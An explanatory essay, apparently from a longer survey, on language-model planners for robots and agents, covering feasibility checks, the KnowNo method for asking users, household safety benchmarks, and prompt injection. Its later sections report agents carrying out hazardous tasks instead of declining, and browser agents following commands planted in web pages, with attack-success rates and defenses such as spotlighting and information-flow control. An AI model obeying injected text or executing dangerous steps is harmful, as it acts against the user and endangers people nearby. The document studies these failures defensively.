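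Apparently the models could do much of the household planning from text alone. The simulator supplied a list of actions and reported when one failed, so the models could often learn what was possible without images, much as in ALFWorld. A high score on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that a planner can judge feasibility from camera images. Among GPT-4o's failures, planning errors were the most common, and perception errors mattered much more in arm control than in household planning.

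Butter-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, had language models control a real robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The models used simple commands, such as driving to a position or taking a picture, so they didn't have to control difficult movements. The job was to deliver butter to a person, which included finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting until someone had picked up the butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with planning routes in several stages and understanding what people expected.

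Andon Labs also found that extra training for embodied reasoning did not raise a model's score on Butter-Bench, which seems to conflict with Google's result. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Google compared its planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, while the top scorer on Butter-Bench was the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's tasks also required handling objects, which a vacuum cleaner can't do. Training for physical reasoning may help a planner choose what to grasp but not recognize that somebody hasn't taken the butter yet.

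### What a separate check can still add

The usual argument for separate scores is that people can inspect them, replace them and use them to block an impossible step. Current designs keep some of this, since people can read the model's written thoughts, which the *Gemini Robotics 1.5* report presents as a safety benefit. But those thoughts don't always match what the model does next, whereas SayCan multiplied its scores and chose the step with the highest product.

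The parts are also still replaceable. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, explain that developers can connect the planner to a VLA or to their own functions. This flexibility has a weakness that SayCan avoided, since every SayCan skill came, at least in principle, with an estimate of when it would work. A planner connected to an unfamiliar robot has only the developer's description. If the robot's gripper is too weak to open a drawer, the planner may not detect the problem until the robot has tried and failed.

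One answer is to put more facts in the prompt, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Their examples are a block the robot can't lift because another block is on top of it, a door that needs a key, and an object that is visible but out of reach. Current planners receive images and could in principle work out all three, but the third also depends on the length of the robot's arm, which a picture of the room may not show.

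Blocking bad steps is the strongest reason to keep a separate check, and its value depends on how good the planner already is. Let $b$ be the share of proposed steps that are bad, $c$ the share of those that the check blocks, and $f$ the share of good steps that it blocks by mistake. It blocks more bad steps than good ones only if

$$b\,c > (1-b)\,f.$$

Suppose the check catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones (both rates are invented). With Gemini 2.5 Flash's planning error rate of 25.5%, it would stop about 20 bad steps and 7 good ones in every 100. With the better planner's 9%, it would stop about 7 bad steps and 9 good ones. These figures overstate the check's benefit, because many planning errors are steps that the robot can do but shouldn't.

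SayCan had the same problem on a small scale when low affordance scores for a bag of chips and a sponge blocked correct steps. As planners improve, mediocre affordance scores hinder more often than they help, which is probably a large part of why designers stopped using them.

The calculation changes when a bad step does more harm than a delay. If carrying out a bad step does ten times as much harm as blocking a good one, the same check is worth having whenever more than about 1.2% of the planner's steps are bad. A robot that fetches apples can reasonably rely on its planner and try again, but a separate check is more useful for one that carries knives or hot water, even if it is as crude as the rule in Grounded Decoding that checked for the word "knife".

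## Does the agent know when to ask, refuse or distrust what it reads?

Neither ReAct nor SayCan separately checks whether to act at all. Each picks the most promising next action and takes it. This causes trouble when the agent can't tell what the user wants, when the action would do harm, or when a page it reads contains commands written by a stranger. Researchers have since built checks for all three problems. The check for uncertainty has the firmest theory behind it. Household agents have done very badly in tests of refusing dangerous requests.

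### Asking which bowl

Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. SayCan would take the plastic bowl whether it scored the plastic and metal bowls at 0.41 and 0.40 or at 0.80 and 0.01. With the closer scores, a slightly different camera image could make it take the metal one. ReAct does respond to disagreement in its vote over 21 chains of thought, but it does so by searching Wikipedia, never by asking the user.

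Ren and colleagues designed a method called KnowNo to make a robot ask in such cases. The method starts from their lettered multiple-choice question, adds "an option not listed here" as choice E, and treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Because these confidences can be badly off, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers:

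1. Collect $N$ scenarios and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Give each scenario the score $\kappa_i = 1 - (\text{the model's confidence in the right option})$.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let $\hat{q}$ be the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
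5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask a person to choose.

Say that in nine past scenarios the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10, and that the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$, so $\hat{q}$ is the eighth-smallest score, which is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. The program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.35. (All these numbers are invented.)

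| Request | Confidence in plastic bowl | Confidence in metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48 | 0.40 | Both bowls | Asks which one |
| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.88 | 0.05 | Plastic bowl | Goes ahead |

The threshold works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones. If all ten are ranked by the model's confidence in the right option, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. The program excludes the right option only if the new scenario ranks in the bottom two, which has a 20% chance of happening.

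This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model has less confidence in the right options, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the answer letters D and E. With KnowNo it still reached the target for correct plans, but it needed help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

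In a task with several steps, each step changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent samples from one distribution. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each task as a single case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They apply the threshold derived from these scores at every step.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot, with human help, will complete at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of its tasks. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, so it doesn't cover a robot that was calibrated in an office kitchen and then used in a workshop. The text given to the model must also describe the relevant objects, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer correctly.

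The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. If nine in ten requests are for drinks and the rest involve the microwave, a robot that gets 90% of the drink requests and 40% of the microwave requests right still meets a target of 85%.

Nine past cases would be far too few in practice, because an unlucky set would give a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They also set the threshold more cautiously, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% then requires aiming for roughly 89%.

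The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of 75%. The comparison method adds options, starting with the one the model is most confident in, until their combined confidence passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

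| Robot | Method | Correct plans (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks with a request for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen robot | Combined confidence | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen robot | Never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Sorting arm | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting arm | Combined confidence | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting arm | Never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |

Asking helped a great deal, and the plans met both targets. The kitchen robot still completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its decisions.

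The robots also asked often. The kitchen robot's first choice was wrong in about 38% of tasks, but it asked in 67%, so in at least 29% of tasks it asked when its first choice would have been right. The researchers made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose, so some of those right choices would have been lucky guesses, and ordinary requests should need fewer questions.

A simpler method is to have the model state whether it is certain. In a simulation, this worked well at some success levels, but the user could not set the error rate. Counting the model's answers to 20 different prompts also did well, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 answers was right.

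Later work has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer questions. *LBAP* (2024) decides whether to ask by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of feasibility, SayCan's second factor. The robot could then rule out a bowl it can't reach instead of asking about it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner itself to leave fewer options above the threshold and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

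*CovNav* (2026) instead uses the threshold to decide whether a robot searching for an object can respond quickly or should reason for longer. This avoids interrupting the user with a question, but more reasoning can't reveal which of two suitable bowls the user had in mind.

### A useful step that does harm

KnowNo can prevent an accident with the metal bowl only if the robot is unsure. If the user asks for the metal bowl by name, one option stands out and the robot goes ahead without asking.

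SayCan has the same problem. For the metal bowl, the language score might be 0.90 and the affordance score 0.95, giving a very high product of 0.86. A better arm would raise the score further. Here the robot would cause harm by completing the task, whereas with an open can it would cause harm by failing and dropping the can.

A rule that took this into account would need another factor:

$$p(\ell \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)\; m(i, s, \ell),$$

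where the first two factors are SayCan's language and affordance scores, and $m$ is 1 if the step is permissible and 0 if it isn't. Grounded Decoding's rule against commands containing the word "knife" is a crude factor of this kind. The difficulty is that $m$ depends on the situation. Putting a bowl in the microwave is fine if the bowl is plastic, and handing someone a knife is fine if they are chopping onions. Word filters can't make that distinction, so the robot needs a model that can judge the scene.

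### Refusing a request and noticing a hazard

SafeAgentBench (2024) tests whether agents refuse dangerous household tasks in a simulator. Of its 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous. Some instructions are plainly dangerous, such as "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". Others describe the danger more abstractly or put a risky step inside a longer task. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous tasks.

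Failure to see the danger doesn't fully explain this. Another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, scores perception, planning and execution separately on 1,350 hazardous tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even models with strong perception refused almost no tasks. So giving the planner camera images, as Google's newer robots do, is not enough unless the planner also changes its plan when it recognizes a danger.

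The ASIMOV benchmark, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests a model's judgment separately from its actions. The model receives an instruction and a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and must decide whether following the instruction would be desirable. The paper compares the model's answers with people's. It also tests whether it helps to give the model a "constitution", a written set of rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model could supply the factor $m$, but the AGENTSAFE results suggest that a model can pass a test of recognizing danger and still carry out a dangerous plan.

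Refusal is the wrong response when the request is harmless and the danger comes from something in the room. If a user asks for soup and a towel is lying on the burner, the robot should move the towel and then heat the soup. SayCan probably wouldn't do this. Its language model receives no image and the request doesn't mention a towel, so "pick up the towel" would get a low score. A test of refusal wouldn't measure this ability, because an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

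*IS-Bench* (2025) tests this second ability with 161 household scenarios that contain 388 safety risks. It checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point in the task, since moving the towel after lighting the burner is too late. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

An agent can also seem safe because it fails at many tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) ran a planner based on GPT-4o on SafeAgentBench's long tasks. The planner completed 42% of them safely and 8% unsafely, and left 50% unfinished. Of the tasks it finished, then, it did 16% unsafely. If the planner became more capable without becoming more careful, it would probably do more harm.

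*SafeMind* also introduces an agent with added safety checks. It refused more dangerous requests than the other agents tested, completed more of the long tasks safely, and left fewer unfinished. So extra caution doesn't always make an agent less useful. *RoboSafe* (2025) puts a separate guard around the agent while it runs. It also measures performance on ordinary tasks, because a guard that blocked everything would otherwise look ideal.

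The scenes in these tests are still much simpler than a home. *CAPSafe* (2026) reports that SafeAgentBench has about four objects per scene and three steps per task, and that two other benchmarks put just one hazard in each scene. *CAPSafe* uses long tasks with many objects and several hazards at once, including actions whose safety depends on an object's properties and condition. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has 3,403 scenarios and scores refusal of dangerous operations separately from prevention of spills, unstable placements and other damage. Separate scores are useful because an overall score could hide that an agent refuses well but fails to notice these other hazards.

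Most of these refusal rates come from 2024 and 2025 models, and the best current planners may do better. But the low rates show that ordinary training in planning doesn't automatically teach an agent when to decline.

### Commands inside observations

In ReAct, the context $c_t$ is a single sequence of text containing the user's instructions, the agent's thoughts and everything the environment has returned. If a web page contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow it as though the user had written it, which researchers call prompt injection.

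Ordinary software has long dealt with a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. For example, a database can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it processes commands and data alike as text.

The barrier would be hard to add because observations are supposed to influence the agent. In the exemplar about Milhouse, the agent answered "Richard Nixon" because it had read that on a page. A repair agent that reads a manual has to follow the manual's instructions. The model therefore can't ignore every instruction from outside, and has to judge which ones serve the user's request.

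AI companies now measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers its successor. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives a robustness score for OpenAI's model, which the last row of the table converts into a failure rate.

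| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, without added safeguards | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, with added safeguards | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of injection through outside content | 2.9 |

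The tests differ too much to rank the two companies, but they show that safeguards around a model can matter more than the model's own resistance. The safeguards cut Opus 4.8's rate by a factor of about 60.

If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who tried 24 times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a system can block somebody who keeps trying, but an agent that reads thousands of pages will meet many more than 24 attempts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

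Progress has also been uneven. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test but had one weakness elsewhere. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that weakness as text that users paste in themselves. Such text is hard to handle because it arrives inside the user's own message, with little to show that someone else wrote it.

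In tests of coding and computer use without its production safeguards, the same model also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. An agent can evidently get better at resisting a stranger's commands while getting worse at refusing a user's malicious requests.

### Defenses that don't rely on the model's judgment

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes several defenses that Microsoft uses against malicious instructions in the text a model reads. Firmer standing instructions make the model harder to redirect, a technique called spotlighting marks text from untrusted sources so the model can recognize it, and a separate detector looks for attacks. These defenses make attacks less likely to succeed, but each can miss some.

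In information-flow control, the program around the model tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces fixed rules about what that data may influence. A rule might forbid the agent to email an address it found on an unknown web page. The rule holds even if the model has been fooled, but it also blocks legitimate requests, such as when a user asks the agent to write to the address on a shop's contact page.

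Yao and colleagues took the simplest precaution and gave ReAct no dangerous actions. They explain in their ethics statement that the agent could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and that its purchases on WebShop were not real. Neither site contained private information. A misled agent could still waste steps or return a wrong answer.

Leaving out risky actions makes an agent safer, but it also removes whatever those actions were useful for. A shopping agent that can't buy leaves the purchase to the user, and an email agent that can't send only writes drafts. Removing a kitchen robot's skill for putting things in the microwave would keep metal bowls out of it, but the robot could no longer heat soup. The danger often lies in the combination of a skill, an object and a situation, so a list of allowed skills will tend to be too strict or too loose.

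A compromise is to keep the dangerous action but require the user's approval. Suppose the agent has a chance $p$ of being right, a mistake would cost $L$, and interrupting the user costs $c$. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 98% sure and a question takes one minute of the user's time. Fetching the wrong soda wastes five minutes, so the expected loss from acting is 0.1 minutes and the agent should fetch the soda without asking. If sending a confidential file to the wrong person takes 500 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 10 minutes and the agent should ask first. KnowNo's threshold does not depend on $L$, so it is the same for the soda and the file.

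Training can make a model more careful about such actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take steps that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. A fixed approval rule adds protection when the model's judgment fails. But it relies on the user reading each request, and people are less likely to do that if the agent has already asked them about every routine task, such as fetching a soda.
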